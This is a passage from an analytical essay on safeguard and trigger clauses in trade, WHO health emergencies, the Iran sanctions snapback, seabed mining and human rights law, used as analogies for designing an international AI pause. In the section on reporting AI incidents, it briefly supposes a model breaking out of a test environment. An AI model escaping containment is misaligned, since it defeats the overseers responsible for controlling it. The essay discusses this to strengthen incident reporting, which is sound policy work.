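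The party kept its initiative after the negotiators agreed on the safeguard. The national vote was set for 14 June 2026, before the safeguard could take effect, so the result could not show how well the safeguard works. At most, it could show whether the promise of a safeguard reassures voters, and even that would be hard to separate from their views on housing, wages and the EU.

### When pressure goes round a clause

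Whether a safeguard clause reduces pressure for harsher measures seems to depend mainly on the alternatives. In 2002, steelmakers could get what they wanted through the clause, and President Bush was willing to obey the ruling against its use. By 2018, the wording of the clause, Article XIX, hadn't changed, but the government could use a security law with fewer conditions and didn't fear an appeal.

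Banning one alternative to a safeguard clause isn't enough if governments can turn to others. The 1995 agreement banned voluntary export restraints, but governments could still use antidumping measures, and they did. An AI agreement that allowed a 60-day pause under strict conditions would have the same weakness if members could still restrict the same models through security laws without meeting those conditions. The agreement could require members to use the pause first, or apply the same time limits to any measure with the same effect. However, great powers might refuse to let an agreement limit their security laws.

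A clause also has to address what people are angry about. The Mercosur safeguard responds to a surge in imports, but some farmers object to competing at all with food produced under different rules. Similarly, the Swiss safeguard responds to the speed of immigration, while the initiative is concerned with the size of the population. Such a clause may win over enough moderate opponents to save an agreement, while the remaining opponents keep looking for a way to end it.

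A time limit on a safeguard works only if the problem is temporary. A safeguard can help an industry through a few bad years, but Europe's steelmakers faced a worldwide surplus that lasted more than eight years.

### Testing for injury and testing for danger

A trade safeguard normally follows visible damage, which officials can measure by counting closed factories and comparing this year's sales with last year's. An AI trigger would ideally work before anyone was hurt, so officials would have to judge what a model might do. A threat of injury is also enough to justify a trade safeguard, but investigators can base their forecast on years of import figures. A new model may have no comparable record.

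Trade officials don't always measure neutrally, even with good data. In the United States, the average dumping margin, which is the gap between the fair price and the price charged, rose from 15.5% in the early 1980s to 63% by 2000. The economist Bruce Blonigen, whose work the WTO report describes, attributed the rise mainly to changes in how officials calculated the margin. Other research found that technical factors best explained American decisions about whether dumping had occurred, while political factors best explained decisions about whether it had injured an industry. AI officials might agree on a test score but disagree, under pressure, about whether it meant danger. Letting foreign experts repeat the test would make changes in how officials measured easier to notice, but it wouldn't settle that disagreement.

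If officials wrongly reject a request to protect steel, some factories may close, but the government can help the workers later. Wrongly clearing a dangerous AI model could do much more harm, and that harm could be impossible to undo. This is a reason to require less evidence for a short AI pause than for a trade safeguard, although companies would then face more unnecessary pauses.

If a pause could start on weaker proof, later review would matter more, but the WTO's dispute process is too slow for a short pause. The final ruling on the 2002 steel tariffs came about 20 months after they began. If an AI pause lasted 60 days, even a much faster court would probably rule after it had ended. Reviewers would need access to the model and the test results within days, and the power to end the pause if the evidence didn't support it.

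## Does declaring an emergency provoke harsher measures? Global health

Unlike a trade safeguard, which permits a restriction, a World Health Organization (WHO) declaration of an international health emergency usually comes with advice to countries not to close their borders. Many governments ignore the advice. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, 44 countries imposed travel or trade barriers against WHO's advice, 42 of them after it had declared the emergency.

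Ebola frightens people with or without a declaration, so governments may have been responding to the disease rather than to the declaration. This evidence is therefore weaker support than it appears for critics who expect a trigger to provoke harsher demands.

### How WHO declares an emergency

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members revised in 2005 and now bind 196 countries. When a disease outbreak or similar event occurs, officials in the affected country ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

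WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, applied these conditions to an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Bundibugyo is a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested the outbreak was much larger than doctors had detected. Two travellers from Congo had already fallen ill in Uganda's capital, Kampala.

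An emergency committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who decides whether to declare an emergency. In 2026 he consulted the two governments and declared the emergency on 17 May, two days before the committee first met. The committee then agreed with him, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). No fixed number of cases starts an emergency, so this is a discretionary trigger.

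The Director-General also issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them. In May 2026 he asked Congo and Uganda to screen departing travellers and to stop patients and their contacts from going abroad. He asked neighbouring countries to prepare laboratories and trace contacts. He did not recommend that any country suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers from the affected countries.

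These recommendations aren't binding. Article 43 of the regulations lets a country take stricter measures if they have a scientific basis and no other available measure would protect people equally well while restricting travel less. A government that seriously disrupts travel must explain its reasons to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider but can't punish it. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, Article 43 is an escape clause that carries almost no penalty for use, and their model predicts that governments will use such a clause often.

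### Three explanations for the barriers

Barriers that appear around the time of a declaration could have come about in three ways:

- **The declaration caused them.** Governments that would have left their borders open closed them because WHO had raised the alarm.
- **The outbreak caused both.** The disease got worse, so WHO declared an emergency and governments closed their borders, as they would have done without WHO.
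- **Governments acted first.** They closed their borders before the declaration, which therefore can't have been the reason.

Dates are enough to identify governments that acted first. Telling the other two explanations apart is much harder and requires a long gap between the first news of an outbreak and the declaration. Only one of these four emergencies had a gap of several months.

| Emergency | First public report | Declaration | Gap | Countries that imposed barriers |
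|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 21 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 4 days | 47 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | 44 to 58, depending on the count |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | Nearly all, by April 2020 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | No full count yet |

A ban imposed a week after the 2009 influenza emergency was declared could have been a response to either the disease or the declaration, so this case doesn't separate the explanations. It does help explain why governments impose barriers. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argued that governments use them as political cover. If the disease arrives anyway, a minister who banned flights can say he tried, whereas one who followed WHO's advice may appear to have done nothing. She found that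 democracies with weak health systems, whose leaders had most to fear from an angry public, were more likely than other countries to impose barriers. Some countries banned pork from places with cases of "swine flu", although people don't catch influenza by eating pork.

### The test case of 2014

The Ebola declaration came more than four months after Guinea reported its first cases, when the epidemic had been out of control for weeks. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, used this delay to test whether the declaration itself had provoked barriers. She searched newspapers and government documents to find out whether and when each of WHO's 194 members imposed barriers during a 305-day period.

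Of the 44 countries that imposed travel barriers, only Gambia and Bahrain acted before the declaration. Gambia told airlines to cancel flights from the affected countries in April, lifted the order in May, and barred travellers in September. The other 42 started on or after 9 August, the day after the declaration, and almost half of all 44 acted within about two weeks of it. About 90 days after the declaration, countries stopped adding barriers, even though the epidemic was still growing.

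Worsnop then compared the number of countries that imposed barriers each day with the number of Ebola cases or deaths. Neither predicted new barriers. With cases held constant, about 1.29 more countries a day imposed barriers in the two weeks after the declaration than at other times, or about 18 more over the fortnight. The difference remained when she controlled for the number of newspaper articles with Ebola in their headlines. She also examined each of the other 43 weeks separately, and only the week beginning 12 October stood out. It began just after a nurse in Texas had caught Ebola from a patient and American airports had started screening travellers.

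These results are good evidence that few governments acted before the declaration. They also count against the idea that governments were simply responding to the size of the epidemic, which had been growing for months without prompting many barriers.

However, several other alarming events happened shortly before the declaration. A traveller from Liberia died of Ebola in Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, on 25 July. Two infected American health workers were flown home from Liberia around 2 August. British Airways suspended flights to Liberia and Sierra Leone on 5 August, and Spain had its first patient on 7 August. If a government takes a week or two to draft a travel ban, many of the bans that followed the declaration could have been responses to these events.

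Worsnop points out that countries didn't rush to impose barriers right after the Americans came home, but the first bans after the declaration came only a week later. She also found that African countries were more likely than others to act in the first two weeks. They had the most reason to worry about Lagos, which has flights to much of the continent. Richer countries were not more likely to act, which makes it less plausible that powerful governments became alarmed, pressed WHO to declare an emergency and then closed their own borders.

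The number of countries depends on what counts as a barrier. For *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2016), Rhymer and Speare searched government and travel websites and emailed embassies when the information was missing or contradictory. Of the 187 countries with usable information, 43 had barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Another 15 had imposed other substantial restrictions, such as requiring a medical certificate, bringing the total to 58 countries, or 31%. Worsnop's total is lower partly because she left out countries that only quarantined travellers. WHO put the number at 47 but told her it did not plan to publish the list.

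### Earlier barriers or more barriers

Even if the declaration did cause the barriers in August 2014, it may only have brought them forward. Suppose 44 governments are nervous enough to close their borders eventually. Without a declaration they do so one by one between August and November, each after its own scare, whereas a declaration leads 20 of them to do so in the first two weeks. A regression would show a large jump after the declaration, but all 44 governments would close their borders either way.

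Worsnop's method can detect the jump, but it can't show how many countries would have imposed barriers without a declaration. She presents her argument as an explanation of when many countries act. This limitation is important for the dispute about triggers because critics claim that an alarm leads to restrictions governments would otherwise have avoided, not just to earlier ones.

Older outbreaks suggest that governments impose harsh measures even without a declaration. In 1965, decades before WHO had the power to declare an emergency, 33 countries responded to cholera in Iran, Iraq, Afghanistan and Uzbekistan with stricter measures than the rules allowed. Some required vaccination certificates, while others banned food imports or turned travellers away. Similar barriers followed plague in India and cholera in Peru in the 1990s. In contrast, Worsnop mentions that countries did not impose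 such barriers over Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS), for which WHO never declared an emergency. But MERS spreads less easily between people than influenza, so it might not have led to many barriers even with a declaration.

### COVID-19

When WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against "any travel or trade restriction", according to Worsnop, Kamradt-Scott and colleagues. North Korea had already shut out foreign tourists the week before, and since 29 January Singapore had barred people who had recently visited Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began. On 31 January, the United States announced a ban on most foreigners arriving from China. By the end of February, 38 countries had told WHO about measures that seriously disrupted travel.

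The American ban came one day after the declaration, but also eight days after China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. The lockdown was probably at least as alarming as the declaration. By April, when nearly every country had restrictions, the virus itself was enough reason to impose them.

WHO's advice may also be a poor standard for judging whether a COVID-19 measure was excessive. Australia and New Zealand went beyond it when they closed their borders in March 2020, and they had far fewer deaths in the following year than most rich countries. Exceeding the advice therefore does not prove that a government overreacted. An AI agreement would have the same problem, because a government that went further than the agreed pause might be panicking or might have judged the danger better than the experts.

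### The Ebola emergency of 2026

WHO learned on 5 May 2026 of a deadly, unidentified disease in the Congolese province of Ituri, according to PAHO's *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) related to Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026). A laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May, and Tedros declared the emergency two days later. He advised every country to keep its borders open, and said that closures usually result from fear and that they push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

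The United States announced entry restrictions the next day for recent visitors to Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). Jordan and Bahrain announced bans on 19 May and Canada on 26 May. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) attributes the travel measures to WHO's decision. The timing fits, but the outbreak had become public only two days before the declaration, so countries may have been reacting to the outbreak itself. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, also declared an emergency around the same time, so even a clear effect of official alarms could not be credited to WHO alone.

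The reasons governments gave are more informative. Uganda closed its border with Congo on 27 May because Congolese patients had exposed a growing number of its health workers to the virus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uganda closes its border with Congo* (2026). In October, Uganda barred people who had been in Congo from changing planes in Uganda after a traveller who had passed through the country tested positive in Nigeria, as allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports. Both measures responded to particular events, and Uganda would probably have taken them without a declaration. The declaration is a more plausible cause of the measures in Jordan and Bahrain, since both countries were far from the outbreak and acted within two days of the declaration.

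The American measures became stricter. The first order was to last 30 days and applied to foreigners, but the government soon extended it to permanent residents, according to IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026). On 13 July the United States began keeping its own citizens off commercial flights home from Congo until they had spent 21 days in a third country. This resembles the ratchet that critics of triggers fear. But the outbreak had also become far worse, with more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by mid-November, according to WHO (2026).

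Barriers also had effects beyond the countries that imposed them. The Dutch airline KLM stopped flying to Entebbe, the airport near Kampala, because its crews would have had trouble entering other countries afterwards. The medical article *Ebola* reports a similar effect in 2014, when flights into Liberia fell from 27 a week to six, making it harder to deliver supplies and bring in health experts.

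The European Union responded differently to the same declaration. Its Health Security Committee said on 22 May that even screening arriving passengers was unnecessary. In June the United States urged European governments to impose bans before the football World Cup, and a European Commission spokesperson replied that there was no evidence that more border measures were needed. Governments can respond to an alarm without overreacting, and a standing committee that gives its own public advice may make this easier.

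### An alarm with nothing visible to do

The political-cover explanation suggests why WHO's advice fails. After a declaration, voters in Amman or Ottawa know about the emergency and expect their government to respond. But WHO asks distant countries to do things that few voters notice, such as telling clinics what symptoms to look for. A travel ban is quick and visible, and it mostly hurts foreigners, who can't vote.

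Governments also face few consequences for disregarding WHO. During the 2009 pandemic, most bans on pork targeted the United States, which warned countries to lift them, but Worsnop found no sign that it punished those that refused. WHO can publicise which countries impose excessive measures, but it did not do so in 2009 or 2014. It depends on those countries for money and cooperation.

Worsnop therefore suggests making barriers less rewarding by persuading the public that they don't work, because a ban shields a politician from blame only if voters believe it protects them. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025), in *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations*, argue that WHO's guidance often fails to reach the public. They think opposition parties can pass it on, but will emphasise it or play it down to suit their political interests.

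Unlike WHO's alarm, an AI trigger that started a pause would itself provide a visible response, so ministers would have less need to invent another. The health evidence is therefore more relevant to agreements that only raise an alarm, such as the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, than to agreements with a pause attached. If one government announced that it had received a serious AI warning, and there was no agreed measure to take, it might well do something visible, such as banning the other country's models.

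Another difference is that a travel ban harms the country with the outbreak, while a government that pauses its own AI companies harms businesses that can lobby it. Governments are therefore probably less likely to overreact against domestic models than against foreign ones. A ban on foreign models is the closest AI equivalent of a travel ban, and a trigger could make such bans more likely if it involved publicly naming the country whose model had failed.

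### A higher level of alarm

Until recently WHO could either declare an emergency or not, and it sometimes hesitated because of the possible consequences. In June 2014, two months before it declared the Ebola emergency, an internal briefing warned that affected countries could see a declaration as a hostile act. During a later Ebola outbreak in Congo, WHO's emergency committee advised against a declaration three times between October 2018 and June 2019, partly because it feared that other countries would restrict travel and trade. The committee did not support a declaration until July 2019.

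Reviewers of the 2014 response suggested an intermediate alert, which WHO could issue before declaring a full emergency. Worsnop doubted it would help. She argued that any official warning about a serious outbreak might provoke some governments, and that a later full declaration would provoke them again.

WHO's members eventually added an alert level above the existing international emergency instead of below it. They adopted the amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and these have bound most countries since 19 September 2025. The new level, a "pandemic emergency", applies to an infectious disease that already qualifies as an international emergency. The disease must also be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must require fast international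 action that involves the whole of government and society. When Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal meaning under the regulations.

In July 2025 the United States rejected the amendments, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty and gave WHO too much influence over its health policy. Italy and Israel also rejected them. The amendments don't let WHO order a country to close its schools or borders, so the objection concerned influence more than formal power. The United States then left WHO in early 2026, a few months before the Ebola declaration (HealthDay, *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings*, 2026). An AI trigger would probably meet similar resistance in Washington, even if the body in charge of it could only advise.

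WHO had an early chance to use the new scale in the 2026 outbreak. Tedros said the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, and by 22 May WHO had rated the risk as very high for Congo, high for Uganda and low for countries outside the region. Four countries outside the region, including the United States and Canada, still announced entry bans within ten days, which suggests that the graded alarm did not restrain them.

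More countries might have done so if WHO had not had a higher level to hold back. A single outbreak can't settle the question, and the new scale was unfamiliar. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) described the declaration as WHO's "highest level" of alert, then mentioned the threshold for a pandemic emergency in the next sentence. The public would need to be familiar with the "yellow line" and "red line" proposed for AI developers long before anyone crossed one, because people can't be reassured by a scale they don't know exists.

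### Why countries hesitate to report

A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists, exports and flights within days. In 2003, before the current regulations, China kept WHO experts away from the area where SARS, a new respiratory disease, had emerged. In May 2026, Tedros said that travel restrictions could discourage countries from being open about their cases (Tasamba, 2026, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*). In Kampala on 8 June, he asked governments to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda because it was reporting its epidemic transparently (allAfrica, 2026, *Uganda*). By then, Uganda had closed its own border with Congo.

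Suppose barriers would cost a government $L$, and the foreign help it gets after a report is worth $H$. If it stays silent, there is a probability $d$ that others will discover the outbreak. The barriers then follow anyway, the help comes too late to be worth anything, and the government loses a further $X$ because nobody trusts it. Reporting is the cheaper choice if $L - H$ is less than $d(L + X)$, which means

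$$(1-d)\,L < H + dX.$$

If $H$ and $X$ are each \$100 million and the chance of discovery is 60%, the government will report as long as barriers would cost it less than \$400 million. If the chance is 20%, the threshold falls to \$150 million.

A late report doesn't prove concealment, because governments can't report what they haven't noticed. Congo confirmed the 2026 outbreak weeks late because laboratories had been testing for a more common type of Ebola. Staying silent also doesn't always protect a country from travel bans. The United States, Canada and Bahrain barred travellers from South Sudan as well as Congo and Uganda, although WHO's declaration had named only Congo and Uganda as affected. If neighbouring countries face barriers whether or not they report a case, they have less to lose by reporting one.

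### What this means for reporting AI incidents

An AI company faces a stronger temptation to stay silent than a health ministry does. Somebody will probably discover a large epidemic, because patients turn up at hospitals and travellers carry the virus abroad, but a company may be the only one that knows its model broke out of a test environment. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of discovery is 20% and prompt help from outside experts is worth \$100 million. If a report would start a pause that costs the company \$500 million, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed \$1.5 billion before reporting became cheaper. A company could also avoid having anything to report by not looking for incidents, much as Alaga and Schuett feared that a company pausing alone would test less.

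Raising the chance of discovery would help most. Since 2005 WHO has been able to use information from journalists, doctors and other unofficial sources, so a government can no longer keep an outbreak off WHO's agenda by staying silent. Evaluators inside AI companies and protected whistleblowers could provide similar information about AI. With a 60% chance of discovery, the penalty in the example would only need to be about \$170 million.

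An agreement could also reduce the harm a company suffers for reporting honestly. A joint pause would stop the company's rivals too, so it would not lose its place in the market. No country that reports an outbreak has that protection. The agreement could also treat a company that reported its own failure more leniently than one that outsiders caught, for instance by shortening its pause once it had fixed the fault.

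Confidentiality is harder to judge. The health regulations generally let WHO keep a country's early report from other governments until WHO has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. A similar rule for AI would give investigators a few days before political pressure began. But if the public later learned that officials had known about a dangerous model and kept quiet, demands for an improvised ban would probably be much stronger than if they had announced it at once.

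## What happens when one state can pull the trigger? Sanctions, seabed mining and human rights

WHO's Director-General can declare a health emergency without any government's consent. In three other regimes, individual states hold a similar power. Any one of several governments had the right to bring back UN sanctions on Iran. A government can set a deadline for the body that regulates seabed mining, and one facing unrest can suspend some of its human rights obligations.

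They are evidence on what might happen if an AI pause needed only one government's approval instead of both Washington's and Beijing's.

### How the snapback reversed the veto

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions against Iran's nuclear programme, most of which imposed sanctions. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear work in return for an end to those sanctions. Western governments worried that they could never restore the sanctions if Iran cheated. A sanctions resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, as Russia or China probably would.

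The answer was a procedure called the snapback, in resolution 2231. The Council adopted it unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). It worked as follows:

1. A state in the deal tells the Council about an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
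3. The draft needs nine votes and no veto, like any other resolution of this kind.
4. If the Council hasn't adopted it after 30 days, the old sanctions return.

Russia's veto therefore could not help Iran, because the only draft Russia could veto was one that would keep the sanctions lifted. The United States, Britain and France could each restore the sanctions alone by vetoing that draft. Germany was also in the deal and could start the process, but it had no veto and needed others to defeat the draft.

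The complaining state didn't have to prove that Iran had broken its obligations. The procedure required no such finding by the Security Council, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reported that the Council had made one. The draft resolution of September 2025, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, mentions only what three governments "each believe".

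### A selling point in Congress

President Obama used the snapback to defend the deal to the US Congress, which had 60 days to review it. In a speech in August 2015, he said that America could trigger the return of sanctions without other Council members' support. That answered the objection that Iran would take the benefits and then cheat.

Critics replied, with good reason, that a government would hesitate to use the snapback over a small violation because doing so would put the whole deal at risk. Iran had stated in the deal itself that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the penalty for using the clause was close to the penalty for breaking the agreement.

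In September 2015, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution rejecting the deal, two fewer than they needed. The snapback clause may have helped keep the support of some of the 42 senators who blocked the resolution. But most of them were Democrats supporting a Democratic president, so it's hard to know how many would have voted differently without the clause.

It didn't satisfy the deal's opponents for long. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal and restored America's own sanctions, which needed no vote at the UN. He had likewise used an easier national measure two months earlier, when he imposed the steel tariffs.

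### The failed attempt of 2020

Two years later the Trump administration wanted the UN's sanctions back as well. A UN ban on conventional arms sales to and from Iran was due to expire in October 2020. The United States asked the Council to extend it, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days later, on 20 August, the United States started the snapback.

The other governments objected that a country which had left the deal couldn't use its enforcement clause. American lawyers replied that resolution 2231 listed the United States by name as a participant and set no other condition. In their view, leaving a non-binding political arrangement couldn't change a right written into a Council resolution.

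Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected this argument, and the Council's president declined to put a draft to a vote. In September the United States announced that the sanctions had returned. Almost every other government treated the sanctions as still lifted, and in February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the claim.

The drafters named the states that could use the snapback but didn't say what would happen if one of them left the agreement. Even an automatic procedure therefore depends on other governments accepting that a state has validly started it. In an AI agreement, a member that had stopped complying might try to pause the companies of members that were still complying.

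### Britain, France and Germany use it

The three European governments in the deal had started its separate dispute procedure in January 2020, when Iran was already exceeding the limits, but they did not use the snapback for another five years. By the summer of 2025 they were running out of time, because the right to restore sanctions would end when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran had stopped cooperating with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects them. The Europeans offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran's response didn't satisfy them, and they notified the Council on 28 August.

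On 19 September the Council voted on a draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Four members voted for it and nine against, so it failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until 18 April 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days.

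The reversed vote still decided the outcome. Under the ordinary procedure, sanctions can pass with nine votes, but Russia and China could have vetoed them.

Iran's case returned to the ordinary procedure the following year, which allows a rough comparison with the snapback. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any new sanctions, according to the Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The snapback took 30 days, but the ordinary procedure was slow even when the great powers agreed. After the previous referral, in February 2006, the first sanctions did not come until December, according to NIAC's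 *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*.

### The reaction in Iran

As soon as the three European countries announced the snapback, members of Iran's parliament drafted an urgent bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Avaz's *Iran pred mogućim povlačenjem iz nuklearnog sporazuma* quotes one of them, Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani, who called the bill parliament's minimum response. He said talks with the three countries were now pointless, though he thought the snapback only restored old sanctions. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi called the snapback illegal.

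Inspections also suffered. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo in early September on how to resume them, but after the sanctions returned, Araghchi said the agreement could no longer be the basis for cooperation.

Iran also denied that the sanctions existed. In an October letter, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the Europeans' procedure "a clear abuse of process" and said that resolution 2231 had ended on schedule, along with all the earlier sanctions. Russia and China supported that position. They had been unable to veto the snapback, but they could still refuse to enforce the sanctions.

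These events seem to support the critics who expect triggers to provoke harsher demands, although here the demands came from the targeted country, which threatened to leave. The evidence that the snapback caused those demands is also weaker than the timing suggests, because Iranian members of parliament were already preparing an exit bill in June 2025, days after Israel's first strikes and more than two months before the snapback.

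The next big push also followed an attack. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a new bill to leave the NPT reached parliament in late March. Its supporters cited the strikes on nuclear sites, according to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. One complained that the treaty had "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented further attacks.

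Support for leaving has since spread beyond parliament. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, named a former foreign minister and the secretary of the Expediency Council, which advises the supreme leader, among those who wanted a bill on the agenda. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire en Iran*, 2026). Later that month the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament could pass an exit law very quickly if the leadership decided on one.

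Iran's leadership had not withdrawn. Araghchi said on 1 November that Iran was still a member and was keeping its commitments. The snapback probably gave supporters of withdrawal a better argument for some months, but two wars helped them much more.

The nuclear deal did not survive. It was already weak, since the United States had left and Iran had long exceeded its limits, and the snapback removed the main benefit Iran still got from it. Meanwhile, inspectors lost track of enough uranium for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran had denied access to the bombed sites since June 2025, so the snapback didn't cause that problem, but it didn't solve it.

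### The two-year deadline on the seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Outside national waters, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a company mine them only if it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a member state sponsors it. The Authority, which has about 170 members, has issued contracts for exploration, but its members have argued for years about the rules for commercial mining.

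Industrial countries had feared that opponents would block mining by never finishing the rules. A 1994 agreement that changed the convention's mining provisions therefore set a deadline. If a state says that one of its companies intends to apply for a mining contract, the Authority's 36-member Council must complete the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and a company has applied, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application without the finished rules.

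Lawyers disagree about whether those words oblige the Council to approve an application. Under the agreement, once the Authority's expert commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its groups of states. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the application is approved. Like the snapback, this procedure favours the side that gets its way if nothing is decided.

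Unlike a pause, this trigger lets an activity start. The closest AI equivalent would be a ban on large training runs that a member could end after two years if governments hadn't agreed on safety rules.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, triggered the two-year deadline in the summer of 2021. It sponsored a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wanted to mine the Pacific seabed. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 before the rules were finished.

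### How the call for a moratorium grew

In 2019 Fiji's prime minister proposed a ten-year moratorium on seabed mining, and Papua New Guinea and Vanuatu supported him. At the UN Ocean Conference in June 2022, a year after Nauru's request, Palau launched an alliance of states that wanted a moratorium. The number grew quickly, by a count that campaign groups in the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition keep:

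| Date | States calling for a moratorium, pause or ban |
|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 12 |
| July 2023, when the deadline passed | 21 |
| August 2024 | 32 |
| June 2025 | 37 |
| July 2025 | 38 |

The count combines different demands. France wanted a ban, for example, while Germany wanted a "precautionary pause" until scientists knew more about the damage.

Nauru's request came before most of this growth, but the European Parliament had already called for a moratorium in 2018. In March 2021, three months before the request, BMW, Volvo, Google and Samsung SDI promised not to use deep-sea metals until more research was done. The deadline gave these campaigns a date and a forum, as a shared threshold might do for people with different worries about AI.

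It also seems to have made some governments take positions they could otherwise have avoided. France and Germany both sponsored exploration contracts, so they had some interest in future mining, but in late 2022 both publicly opposed starting soon. As long as the rules were years away, neither had to choose. New research on deep-sea life and pressure from voters may also have persuaded them.

The pace of growth suggests that the deadline wasn't the only cause. The number of states calling for a pause rose from a handful to 21 in the two years after Nauru's request, then by another 17 in the next two, when there was no deadline. The threat of mining remained, though, because a company could now apply at any time. Most plausibly, the deadline led governments to turn scattered objections into official policy much sooner, and they then persuaded each other. Without it, many of the same governments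 might have asked for a pause only when the rules were nearly ready.

The Council responded by delaying. In July 2023 it aimed to finish the rules in 2025, and its members said that commercial mining should not begin without them. The rules were still unfinished when its July 2025 session ended. By then the 38 states had not obtained the moratorium they wanted, though no company had a mining contract.

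### Washington offers another way

The Metals Company had meanwhile turned to the United States. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under a 1980 American law, including for areas outside national waters. The company's American subsidiary applied five days later. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, so the application was not subject to the Authority's rules or its deadline.

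The company said it had lost patience with the Authority, which had missed its own deadline. More generous rules might have kept the company inside the system. But the Trump administration wanted the metals, mainly to depend less on China, and might have issued licences anyway.

If governments kept extending an AI pause with a fixed end date, companies might likewise look for a country outside the agreement. A data centre is easier to move than an ore deposit, although a company would still need many advanced chips.

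### Suspending human rights

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, lets a government suspend some of its obligations in an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. Under Article 4, the government must first officially proclaim an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It may suspend rights only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may never suspend some rights, such as freedom from torture. It must tell the UN Secretary-General which rights it has suspended and why, and when the suspension ends.

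A government can suspend some human rights in an emergency without any other state's agreement. Individuals and other states in the treaty can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee afterwards, but states rarely challenge each other. Their own interests are seldom at stake, because the people who lose rights are mostly the government's own citizens.

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), searched for every notice filed under the covenant and the European and American human rights conventions and found 586, from 33 states. Peru filed 264 of them because its constitution limits an emergency to 60 days and each extension led to another notice. The number of notices is therefore a poor measure of how often states use the clause. A better measure is the number of years in which a state had at least one derogation in force, which totals 232 across all states.

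Between 1977 and 2007, the countries in these treaties spent a combined 1,193 years in a state of emergency and derogated in only about 20% of them. By itself, that might suggest governments use the clause sparingly.

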